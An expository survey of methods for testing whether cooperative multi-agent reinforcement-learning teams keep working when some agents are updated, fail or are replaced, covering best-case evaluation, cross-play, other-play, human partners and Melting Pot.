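# Testing whether a multi-agent system still works when some of its agents change

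## What a partial change is and how a team of learning agents is scored

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in one environment, each choosing its own actions. Standard examples are warehouse robots, self-driving cars, and the carriers that move parts between machines in an automated factory. In *Multiagent Systems*, an early survey of the field, Stone and Veloso (2000) defined an agent as an entity in an environment, with goals, actions and knowledge of its domain. They noted that researchers had not generally agreed on a definition. Theirs is good enough for most purposes.

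Many multi-agent systems now learn to work together instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers usually score a trained team by running it with every agent in place. In daily use, the team rarely stays that way for long. An operator updates some of the robots, a sensor fails on another, or an intruder takes control of one. Researchers disagree about how to test whether a system still works after such changes.

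### Agents that learn as a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has seen and done so far to its next action. In the cooperative case, all agents receive one shared reward, and their individual policies together form the joint policy, written π (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

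The return is a weighted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. The return varies from run to run because the starting conditions, and often the agents' choices, involve chance. Researchers therefore use its expected value, J(π). When the agents using π learned together in a single training run, they are called the training team, and J(π) is their score.

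When agents share a reward, it is unclear which of them earned it. The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use what all the agents observe and do, and often the true state of the environment. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it has seen itself. Amato describes this as the most common arrangement, and *SACHI* (2026), a paper on coordination between agents, still describes it as the dominant one. Value decomposition, a family of methods within this approach, splits an estimate of the team's return into one part per agent, so that each agent can choose its actions using its own part. QMIX, a widely used example, combines the parts through a learned network in which raising one agent's part never lowers the estimate for the team.

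The combining network is used only during training. After deployment, each robot keeps its own policy, and there is no central component to coordinate the robots again when one starts to behave differently.

### What counts as a partial change

A partial change occurs when some, but not all, of the agents in a system change their behaviour. For example, an operator might install new software on two of eight warehouse robots that learned together, while the other six keep the same policies. In *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, Phan (2023) names three causes: updates, manipulation, and flaws in hardware or software.

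The cause of the change determines what one can reasonably ask of the six robots that stayed the same. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) make this distinction explicitly in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*. After an update, the newcomers still want the boxes delivered, and the rest of the team should collaborate with them. After a failure, the affected robots may be of no use as collaborators, and the rest should keep going as well as they can. Manipulation is harsher still, because an intruder may make a robot work against the task on purpose.

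Phan calls all of these internal disturbances and separates them from external ones, such as an earthquake or a collapsed shelf that closes an aisle, which occur in the environment whatever the agents do. A good deal of research on resilience concerns the external kind. For instance, *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (Shraga, Azran and colleagues, 2021) studies how groups of agents cope with unexpected changes in their surroundings. A collapsed shelf stays where it fell, so the robots can learn a way round it. But a changed robot moves among the others and reacts to them, and if somebody has manipulated it, it can head for the spot where it does the most damage.

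The border is not perfectly sharp. In some of the tests in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao et al., 2025), a single agent acts on a mixture of policies, with a weight of 0.8 on its own and 0.2 on another policy. This is a weak partial change. Replacing the old policy entirely is a stronger change, and it matters most for updates.

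Authors use "resilience" to mean different things. Phan means a system's ability to withstand disturbances. Li and colleagues call that robustness and reserve "resilience" for recovery. To measure recovery, they put the system into a disturbed state, remove the disturbance, and measure the return from that point on. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) requires both absorbing the disturbance and then restoring performance. Li and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the literature on learning agents mixes these meanings up. In what follows, resilience means how well the unchanged agents keep performing after a partial change. This is closer to what Li and colleagues call robustness, since the replaced agents in the tests by Phan's group stay replaced for the whole run.

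### Graceful degradation

The standard Phan applies comes from distributed computing, where a service runs on many machines and some of them will eventually break. As Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) recall in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, engineers copy functions across machines, or spread them out, rather than trying to foresee every fault. The service can then survive the loss of any one component. It may get slower or do less, but it does not stop, a property called graceful degradation.

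Stone and Veloso had already counted this among the main reasons for using several agents. If one processor controls everything, a single failure can bring down the whole system, whereas agents that share control and responsibility widely enough can tolerate the loss of one or more agents. By this reasoning, a larger team should be more resilient, because more agents are available to take over the work.

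But having several robots that can do the same job does not guarantee that the team can work without some of them. If two of the eight robots break down in a corner and the other six carry on, the warehouse loses about a quarter of its output, which most operators would call graceful degradation. If instead the six had learned to wait at a crossing until one of those two had passed, they wait forever and the warehouse stops, even though the six still work. The two teams could have had the same J(π) before the breakdown.

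A low score after a partial change is evidence against the unchanged agents or their training only if a better score was possible. In the simulated factory that Phan and colleagues used in their experiments, hostile agents can block the entry path, and no policy can then get the other agents inside.

### Scoring a changed team

Let C be the set of agents that newcomers replace, and let σ be the newcomers' policies. The unchanged agents keep their part of the joint policy, written π∖C. The score after the change is then

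J(π∖C, σ).

If C is empty, there are no newcomers and the expression reduces to J(π). This is best-case evaluation, which scores a system with its exact training team. It is one of a very large number of possible tests, and the only one that requires no further choices. For every other test, the evaluator must specify which agents leave, which agents join, how many change, and whose performance the score counts.

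A small game from *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these choices matter. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. In the warehouse, the equivalent is three robots at the mouth of a narrow aisle with one box at the far end. If exactly one robot enters, it fetches the box. If more than one enters, they jam, and if none does, the box stays. Suppose that in the training team, robot 1 always enters and robots 2 and 3 always wait, so the team succeeds every time. Simple arithmetic then gives the results after various replacements.

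| Who leaves | What the newcomer does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | – | 1 |
| robot 2 | enters one time in three | 2/3 |
| robot 1 | enters one time in three | 1/3 |
| robots 2 and 3 | each enters one time in three | 4/9 |
| robot 2 | always enters | 0 |

The same stand-in hurts the team twice as much when it replaces robot 1 as when it replaces robot 2. A test that replaced only robot 2 would make this team look more robust than it is.

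The bottom row has two possible explanations. The newcomer may be an antagonist, Phan's term for an agent rewarded for making the task fail (agents that pursue the task are protagonists). Or it may be a well-meaning robot from another team, where its job was to enter the aisle. The score is 0 in both cases, so a test with cooperative strangers isn't necessarily mild, and a score of 0 alone doesn't show that the newcomer was an antagonist.

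The table also shows why a drop in score needs a point of comparison. Next to a stranger who enters one time in three, no pair of robots can succeed more than two times in three. When robot 2 leaves, the remaining pair reaches that maximum, so the whole loss is due to the stranger. When robot 1 leaves, the maximum is the same, but the remaining robots reach only half of it because both keep waiting when one of them should enter. The robots in this example choose only once, so they cannot watch the newcomer first. In longer tasks, a policy can use what the agent has seen so far, and an agent may be able to adjust if its training gave it a reason to learn how.

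Phan and colleagues define the antagonist ratio, R_ant, as the share of a system's agents that are antagonists. If two of eight robots are manipulated, R_ant = 1/4. A ratio of 0 does not by itself make a test a best-case evaluation, which requires C to be empty, because cooperative strangers could have replaced half the team. The number of ways to choose which agents change also grows quickly. There are 28 ways to pick two robots out of eight and 1,820 ways to pick four out of sixteen, without counting the different ways the newcomers could behave. Phan and colleagues therefore repeatedly draw the antagonists' places at random and average over the draws.

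Readers of a results table can easily overlook whose performance the score counts. If each of the eight robots delivers ten boxes an hour and two break down without disturbing the other six, the total falls from 80 to 60, but the average for the unchanged robots is still ten. If the two instead receive better software and deliver twenty each, but cut across the others' routes and slow them to seven each, the total rises to 82 even though the six unchanged robots deliver 30 per cent less than before. Wang and colleagues score the whole mixed team by its shared reward. In their 2021 experiments, Phan and colleagues count only the protagonists under test and divide by their number, so newcomers change the score only through their effect on the others. The total is suitable for an operator who wants to know whether the warehouse will meet its orders, but the second method is better for judging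 the resilience of the unchanged agents.

### Four ways to test

Phan's thesis turns all this into a research question: "How to evaluate resilience in MARL against partial changes?" (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning.) Its starting point is that researchers often test a system with exactly the agents it had in training, and so never consider the possibility of partial change. Four answers are in use:

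- Score the system with its training team, and treat that score as the measure of what it has learned.
- Put its agents together with cooperative partners they have never met, for example agents from a separate training run.
- Train adversaries against the particular system under test, and see how far they can push its score down.
- Confront every system with the same fixed test set of cooperative and adversarial agents, which is Phan's own proposal.

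Part of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether a high J(π) already predicts a good J(π∖C, σ). If it does, the other three kinds of test add little information for the effort they take. Anyone who does test with outsiders must decide which ones to include, since the test can only reveal failures with agents that somebody thought to try. They must also decide whether to score the system by its average or its lowest result. Nearly all of these methods were developed on games and simulated factories, so it is still unclear whether they carry over to teams of language-model agents, which coordinate by writing to each other.

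## The case for scoring the team exactly as it was trained

Scoring a team exactly as it was trained became the norm with little explicit argument. Researchers adopted the practice along with benchmarks, which are shared tasks and scoring rules that let laboratories compare results. Defending it means piecing the case together from what benchmark designers wrote about their choices and how they set up their tests.

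### The standard procedure

Much of this work is modeled on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper of the same name. Each unit on one side is controlled by its own learning agent, which observes only what lies within a fixed distance of the unit. The game's built-in program controls the opposing army, following hand-written rules that do not change through learning. The learning side wins if it destroys every enemy unit before time runs out.

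An evaluation on SMAC goes as follows:

1. The researchers pick a battle and train a team on it.
2. After every 10,000 steps of training, they pause the learning and freeze the policies.
3. They run 32 test episodes of the same battle with the same agents. In training, agents sometimes act at random to discover better actions. In the test, each agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value.
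4. They record the share of episodes won, called the test win rate.
5. They repeat all of this in five independent training runs and report the median, together with the range that covers the middle half of the runs.

Samvelyan and colleagues ask users to leave the maps, time limits and opponent difficulty unchanged so that results from different laboratories are comparable. They give no such instruction about teammates, and their procedure tests whichever team has just been training.

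Thirty-two episodes give a coarse figure. For a team that wins half its battles in the long run, the standard error is √(0.25/32), or about 9 percentage points. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter version in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They ask for ten training runs instead of five. They keep the 32 episodes at each pause, then run the best joint policy found during training for another 320, which cuts the standard error in the example to about 3 points. They also call for confidence intervals on everything. These changes make the estimate of J(π) more precise, and the training team stays the same throughout.

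### What researchers report

Gorsane and colleagues based their protocol on a survey of 75 papers on cooperative learning agents published from 2016 to 2022. SMAC was the most popular environment, used in 37 papers, followed by a set of simple movement and communication tasks, used in 33. Half of the papers reported a win rate, and just under a third reported a return. Of the 75 papers, 26 included no measure of how much the results varied.

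The survey also found that researchers commonly test a team only on the map it trained on, under exactly the same conditions. The surveyors recorded details such as the algorithm, environment, metric and number of runs, but not who the teammates were, so we can't tell how many of the 75 papers tested a team with outside partners. When the surveyors recommend testing for generalisation, they mean testing on new tasks and maps.

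Most of the more recent benchmark suites also score the team as it was trained. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven algorithms by running 100 test episodes every 50,000 steps and reporting the mean return of the best policy over five seeds. One of its environments is Overcooked, a cooking game designed to study how AI agents coordinate with humans, but the paper scores it like the others, with the team that trained together. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a survival game, reports the agents' total reward over three seeds in its cooperative version. *TongSIM* (2025), a simulation platform, uses the mean return per agent in the standard configuration. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports the mean percentage of the maximum reward over five seeds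 for its reinforcement-learning baselines.

Designers have changed other parts of the test more readily than the teammates. *SMACv2* (2022), the successor to SMAC, randomises the types and starting positions of the units. The change was justified because some policies could win many of the original battles without using their observations. Researchers still use SMACv2, as in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *StarCraft+* (2025) replaces the rule-following enemy with a second learning team. Both changes make the task harder to memorise, but neither requires an agent to work with a teammate from a different training run.

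Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) checked sixteen earlier benchmarks and games for their suite, *MARL-BattleGrounds*. Only two had full tools for testing zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with partners an agent has never trained with. *MARL-BattleGrounds* has such tools, but its official ranking still rates whole teams as submitted. So best-case evaluation remains the default in late 2026, although some in the field are uneasy about it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the evaluation of learning agents in groups "fragile" and recommends reporting more than the team's return.

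### Measuring what the agents were trained to do

Researchers usually describe a cooperative task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This model specifies a fixed set of agents, the possible states of the environment, what each agent can observe and do, how likely each combination of actions is to lead to each next state, and one reward function that all the agents share. Solving the task means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return:

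π* = argmax J(π).

Papadopoulos and colleagues state the aim of training in essentially this form. If one accepts this aim, best-case evaluation needs no special justification. The algorithm is meant to make J(π) large, and the average return over test episodes estimates J(π). A test with agents the team did not train with measures something the algorithm was not designed to maximise, so a poor result there is weak evidence that the algorithm works badly.

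In practice, training and testing match less closely than this. SMAC's default training reward counts damage and kills as well as victories, and training discounts later rewards, whereas the reported score counts only victories. This mismatch is minor. A more serious problem is that the model has a fixed set of agents and no term for replacing any of them. If the robots in a real warehouse break down, a model without breakdowns represents that warehouse poorly, and a team that is optimal in the model can still be unfit for use.

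A defender could reply that designers should include breakdowns in the model. SMAC already does something like this, since units die mid-battle and their agents can then do nothing. The survivors can't tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. The intact team's win rate therefore partly reflects how well the survivors cope with losses. Similarly, the designer of a warehouse simulator could make robots stop at random moments, and J(π) would then include the effect of breakdowns.

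This reply works well for faults that a designer can describe in advance and whose frequency the designer can roughly estimate. It works less well for updates, because next year's software does not exist yet. It is weaker still against an intruder, who can study the finished team before deciding how the captured robot should behave.

### When the whole team is the product

Samvelyan and colleagues come closest to an explicit defence when they explain why cooperative tasks matter. They write that such tasks suit problems in which "a single user that manages a distributed system" can specify the overall goal. They do not argue that the team will never change, but their single-user setting suggests the strongest argument for best-case evaluation. If one company owns all eight warehouse robots, trains them together and releases them together, the product is the whole team, and a customer who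 buys it will never run robot 3 with robots it wasn't trained with.

Common training practice suits deploying a team exactly as it was trained. Samvelyan and colleagues let all agents on a team share the parameters of one neural network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues do the same for ten of their eleven algorithms. Eight robots can then run eight copies of the same file. The operator can stop the fleet at night, install a new file on every robot and restart in the morning with a different team, also exactly as it was trained. Under these conditions, J(π) for the new file is the right measure, and tests of mixed teams cover a situation that the operator has ruled out.

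Preparing for such situations can also make a team worse under normal conditions. When Phan and colleagues trained agents alongside a large share of antagonists, the agents coped better with antagonists but performed rather poorly when every agent cooperated. An operator whose system really is closed would lose performance to guard against a risk that doesn't exist.

Even then, an average over ordinary episodes gives limited information about the trained team. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the team intact and search for starting positions from which it fails. Their method applies to agents that each learn to estimate the future return. Since the reward is shared, the agents' estimates for the same situation should roughly agree. If one agent estimates a return of 100 for its best action and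 another estimates only 20, their estimates conflict, and the method selects that starting position for a test. In most configurations they tried across four environments, this exposed more low-scoring episodes than random or genetic search without the selection step.

Gross and colleagues point out that earlier testing of cooperative agents concentrated on adversarial disturbances and so neglected failures that occur without interference. These failures deserve attention, although a low return alone does not show whether the agents failed to coordinate or one of them just played badly. This research supports testing the actual team more thoroughly than the standard procedure does.

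The closed-system argument depends on a single owner, simultaneous updates and reliable parts. Simultaneous updates are probably the easiest of these to lose by accident. A warehouse that runs around the clock may update each robot when it comes in to charge. A fleet of eight robots then passes through seven mixtures of old and new versions before the update is complete. If the order is left to chance, there are 254 possible mixtures.

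Suppose that in the game with three robots and one aisle, robot 1 always enters the aisle in the old version and robot 2 always enters in the new one, while the others wait. Both versions score a perfect 1. If the operator updates robot 1 first, no robot enters. If the operator updates robot 2 first, robots 1 and 2 both enter and jam. Updating robot 3 first does no harm, but the next update causes one of the same two failures. Whatever the order, at least one of the intermediate teams never fetches the box, and the operator couldn't tell this from the best-case scores of the two versions.

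Often, no single owner controls all the agents from the start. Samvelyan and colleagues open their paper with self-driving cars as an example of why agents need to coordinate, but cars from several manufacturers share the same road. No manufacturer can retrain all of them or hold back its updates until the others are ready. No single company produces the joint policy on that road, so a manufacturer's score for a fleet of its own cars describes traffic that will rarely occur.

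Reliable parts are a separate matter, because a sensor can fail in a fleet with one owner and perfectly synchronised software.

### Cost, repeatability and the choice of partners

Best-case evaluation is also convenient, which probably explains much of its success. Samvelyan and colleagues note that cooperative tasks avoid the difficulty of deciding "which opponents are evaluated against". The same reasoning applies to partners. If the evaluator never brings in outsiders, nobody can complain that they were too easy, too strange or chosen to favour the evaluator's own method.

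Scoring the team as it was trained also saves computing time. One SMAC training run took 8 to 16 hours on the graphics cards of the time, so five runs on each of 14 battles would take 560 to 1,120 hours for a single algorithm. The ten runs that Gorsane and colleagues recommend would double that. A laboratory with a small budget has reason to resist any test that requires training another population of agents just to serve as partners.

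The simplest partner test, however, would require little extra computation. Five independent runs on a battle produce five separately trained teams. Putting agents from one team into another gives 20 pairings of a host team with a donor team, or 640 episodes at 32 per pairing. Under the protocol's defaults for the class of algorithms that needs fewer resources, a single training run of two million steps already includes 6,400 test episodes, with 32 at each of 200 pauses. Testing every possible replacement would take far more computation, and adversaries need training of their own, but the added computation is not a convincing reason to leave out outsiders altogether.

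The claim to repeatability also needs qualification, because fixing the teammates removes only one of many sources of variation. Gorsane and colleagues compared published scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their survey, on a single SMAC battle. They found that the scores differed between papers even after accounting for the game version, the length of training and the other details that the papers mentioned.

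Scoring the team exactly as it was trained still requires the evaluator to make choices that can change the result. Using the original SMAC data, Gorsane and colleagues first confirmed that QMIX outperformed VDN, a simpler value-decomposition method, over all 14 battles. They then kept only six battles, a typical number for a paper, with two each from the easy, medium and hard groups. QMIX's advantage disappeared, and VDN appeared to learn from less experience. Researchers handle this problem by agreeing on a fixed set of battles, and in principle they could agree on a fixed set of partners too.

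### Leaving failures to the engineers

Another reason to score the team as it was trained is that other parts of a working system can deal with failures. In a warehouse, engineers can add monitors that detect a stalled robot, switches that cut its power, and a stock of spares. If the robots share one network, a spare can load the same file and take over the missing robot's role, which restores the training team. The learned policies then need to be good only at the task.

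This division of labour is sensible where faults are obvious and replacement is quick. Engineers can also inspect and test a power switch much more easily than a neural network. But the remaining robots must keep working until the repair. If the spare takes ten minutes to arrive, seven robots have to manage for that long without the eighth, which may be blocking an aisle. Whether they can depends on their policies, and a best-case score measures this only if the simulator included such breakdowns. Li and colleagues describe tuning in ideal simulated environments as common practice, and found that it helps less under larger disturbances.

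Monitoring also catches only changes that produce a visible symptom. A robot whose position sensor has drifted by half a metre still moves, responds to messages and delivers some boxes. An intruder who has taken over a robot can keep its status reports normal while using it to obstruct the others. Neither case triggers an alarm, so no spare arrives, and the other seven robots have to work with the changed one for as long as it stays in service.

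## The case for testing with unfamiliar cooperative partners

Some loss of output is expected while a robot with a drifting sensor stays in service. A collapse in output is more worrying when the newcomer is good at the job and shares the goal of delivering the boxes. Some researchers therefore think the first test of any team member should be whether it can work with competent partners it has not worked with before.

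People routinely cooperate with partners they don't know. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of footballers who join a pick-up game in a country whose language they don't speak. A good player soon sees how strong the others are and picks a position to suit. The same situation arises for machines when several organisations send rescue robots to one earthquake, or when a new program has to cooperate with an old one that nobody can change any more. The paper calls this ad hoc teamwork and challenges the field to build agents that are good at it.

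### Two candidates for one place

One proposed procedure measures progress by comparing two candidate agents, a₀ and a₁, as substitutes in many different teams. It requires a range of tasks D, a pool of possible teammates A, and a score for how well a team does a task.

1. Draw a task from D.
2. Draw a team of at least two agents from A whose expected score on this task reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
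4. Put a₀ in the empty place, run the task and add the score to a₀'s total. Do the same with a₁, using the same task and the same teammates.
5. Repeat with new draws. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for this pool and these tasks.

The minimum score excludes teams that could not have done the task anyway. A team may still pass because the removed member compensated for the others, but both candidates then work with the same weak teammates.

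The team of three robots at the mouth of the aisle succeeds if exactly one of them enters. Suppose every team in the pool has one robot that always enters and two that always wait. In a third of the draws, the candidate replaces the robot that enters. A candidate that always waits therefore succeeds two times in three, and one that always enters succeeds one time in three. The waiting robot scores higher, although a team of three such robots would never fetch a box. If the task ran for many rounds, a better candidate could wait once, see whether another robot entered, and then take the missing role, succeeding almost every time. Unlike best-case evaluation, the procedure rewards this kind of adjustment.

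This kind of test evaluates the newcomer, whereas resilience concerns the agents that stay. The skills overlap, because both sides have to notice what the other is doing and adjust, but they are not identical. One newcomer among seven settled robots can fit in with the group, but if all seven adjust to the newcomer at once, they may get in each other's way.

### How training together produces private conventions

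When agents learn only with each other, nothing in their training favours habits a stranger could guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they get 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. Strangers can do no better than choose at random, which earns 1/10 of a point on average.

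Suppose one of the ten levers now gives a score of only 0.9, while the other nine still give 1. Self-play, in which a learning algorithm controls both players and improves them together, soon finds a pair that scores 1 by settling on one of those nine levers at random. If two such pairs learn separately and then swap partners, the new partners agree one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. A pair that had settled on the 0.9 lever would rank lower in best-case evaluation. But that lever is the only one that stands out, so separately trained agents could all choose it and score 0.9 with strangers too.

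Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, looks for the choice that stands out. It starts from a list Φ of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that change nothing of substance, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. The agent trains with a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabelling φ. For two agents with policies π¹ and π², the goal is to maximise

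the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ.

Suppose both policies pull the 0.9 lever with probability p. After the shuffle, the players agree on one of the other levers only by chance, so their average score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is 0.11 at p = 0, 0.25 at p = ½ and 0.9 at p = 1. In 30 training runs, the other-play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and still scored 0.9 with unfamiliar partners, while the self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with unfamiliar partners.

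Not every task has such a lever. The three robots at the aisle are interchangeable, and if they choose only once, the best rule they can all follow is to enter with probability 1/3. This succeeds 4/9 of the time, much less often than a team with fixed roles.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

To measure how private a method's conventions are, researchers train K pairs separately and fill in a K × K matrix M. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the mean score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. Partners that trained together are on the diagonal. The two averages and the gap between them are

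self-play score: SP = (1/K) · Σ Mᵢᵢ

cross-play score: XP = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ Mᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

gap = SP − XP.

In the lever game, agents trained with self-play have a self-play (SP) score of 1 and a cross-play (XP) score of about 0.11, a gap of 0.89. Agents trained with other-play score 0.9 on both, so the gap is zero.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already used such a matrix to study what they call joint policy correlation. They divide the gap by the self-play score to get the share of reward that an agent loses with an unfamiliar partner. Their agents learned in pairs, each treating the other as part of its environment. On each map, all the pairs trained by the same method and differed only in their random seeds. In laser tag, where an agent earns a point for tagging the other, the pairs'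 combined score on a small map fell from 30.44 with the training partner to 20.03 with an unfamiliar one, a loss of 34.2 per cent. On a larger map, where the agents could see less of the game, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7 per cent.

Two other games showed hardly any loss, with 0.3 per cent when the agents collected apples and 2.2 per cent when each had to reach its own destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games did not require coordination. The loss from training together therefore depends on how much the task leaves the agents to work out between themselves.

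They also reduced the loss by training each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single co-learner. On the larger laser-tag map, the score with unfamiliar partners rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while the score with the training partner fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72. In the game with destinations, where there was almost no loss to reduce, the same method lowered the score with the training partner from 108.73 to 90.15.

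The most striking results come from Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to lay five stacks of cards in order, for at most 25 points. Hu and colleagues started from SAD, then the leading learning method for the game, and added either other-play or an extra training task, predicting whether a card is playable, or both. They trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and ran every pairing for 10,000 games.

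| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The four methods look about equal in self-play, where their scores lie within 0.16 points of each other, but with unfamiliar partners the best method scores almost nine times as much as the worst. In one mismatched SAD pair, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play the second. Other-play makes such codes harder to establish because each agent sees the colours shuffled differently during training. Even so, one agent learned to use a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, a code that works however the colours are shuffled.

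Cross-play averages can also depend heavily on a single odd agent. When Hu and colleagues removed the worst of the twelve agents trained with other-play alone, the cross-play score rose from 15.32 to 18.28. Removing the worst plain SAD agent raised the score only from 2.52 to 3.02, so those agents failed with nearly every partner.

### People as unfamiliar partners

A small gap between training runs is of limited interest unless it helps predict how agents will do with partners from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues regard cross-play as an easy first check, reasoning that agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work with people. They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all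 their lives in 45 per cent and 85 per cent of games respectively. When two people played the same deck, one with each agent, the other-play agent did better on 15 decks out of 20, tied on two and did worse on three. The sample is small and involves only one agent of each kind, but the difference is large. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so a good score in that kind of test does not guarantee a good result with people.

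Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why agents trained by self-play could succeed against people in Go and still fail when working with them in a cooking game. In a competitive game, an agent gains when its opponent plays badly. In one of their small examples, an agent that expects 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 against a careless one. When an agent and its partner share a reward, an unexpected mistake by the partner hurts both. In the matching cooperative example, the agent plans for 8 points and gets 1.

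They built their simplified version of Overcooked to test this. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. Some agents learned by self-play, some in a population of three that learned with each other, and some by training with a model that imitates recorded human play. The test partner was a second imitation model, fitted to recordings not used in the agents' training.

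The self-play and population agents did excellently with their own kind, but with the simulated human they struggled to match even an agent that only copied human moves. The simulated human imitates an average player, so it doesn't play very well, but this explains only part of the drop. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the simulated human. It scored less than the self-play agents did with each other, but far more than those agents did with the simulated human.

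The self-play agents could cook well but failed to coordinate with people. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, and waited there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept to one direction of travel for each part of the job and bumped into people repeatedly until the people gave way.

With 60 real players, the pattern was similar but weaker. The agent trained with the human model beat both other kinds of agent in three of the five kitchens and was about level with the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population agents (p < .01). Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' odd habits during play and worked around them, which would have helped the self-play agents most.

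Before this analysis, they removed 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06). Excluding them is reasonable if the goal is to measure how well an agent cooperates with someone who is trying to cooperate. But the games with people who got in the way are also informative for an operator who has to plan for every kind of partial change.

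Overcooked has since become a standard test for such failures. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the human dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes. An agent trained with a population of partners still adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Training on a wider range of conventions can help. In a 25-person study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained this way scored higher in the ring-shaped kitchen than people did on average with an expert human partner.

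### Melting Pot

Studies with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly, and cross-play only covers unfamiliar agents trained by the same method. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, adds a fixed set of other unfamiliar agents. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) divide each test into two parts. The substrate is the physical game, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of agents that the suite's designers trained in advance. Researchers may train the agents they submit, called the focal population, on the substrate as much as they like and by any method, but not with the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population, and its score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

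The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the strangers, as in a warehouse where six of the eight robots are unchanged and two are new. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to pick up the habits of the group they join. Leibo and colleagues justify testing in both modes with the example of a carmaker that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be rare on the road or make up most of the traffic. Another type of scenario fills every place with copies of one focal agent to see whether the group still works if everyone behaves the same way.

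Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial versions of three learning algorithms. Each selfish agent learned from its own reward, while the prosocial agents shared their rewards, as cooperative teams usually do. In a stag hunt, where working together pays well but is risky if the other player does not join in, two of the algorithms got about the same training score in both versions. In the test scenarios, the prosocial versions of those two algorithms scored closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so strangers who did not cooperate could exploit them. Across the suite, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones, but in a game where somebody has to clean a shared river, only prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than chance.

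This result is stronger evidence about selfish strangers than about cooperative ones. Most Melting Pot scenarios mix common and conflicting interests, which suits its designers' broader aim of studying social behaviour but makes it an imperfect test for a warehouse team. The cooking games are closer to a warehouse team's work, but they revealed little in 2021 because no agent learned to score above random play, even in training.

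The scenarios with copies are more directly relevant. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one algorithm did well in training and in the other scenarios, but poorly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

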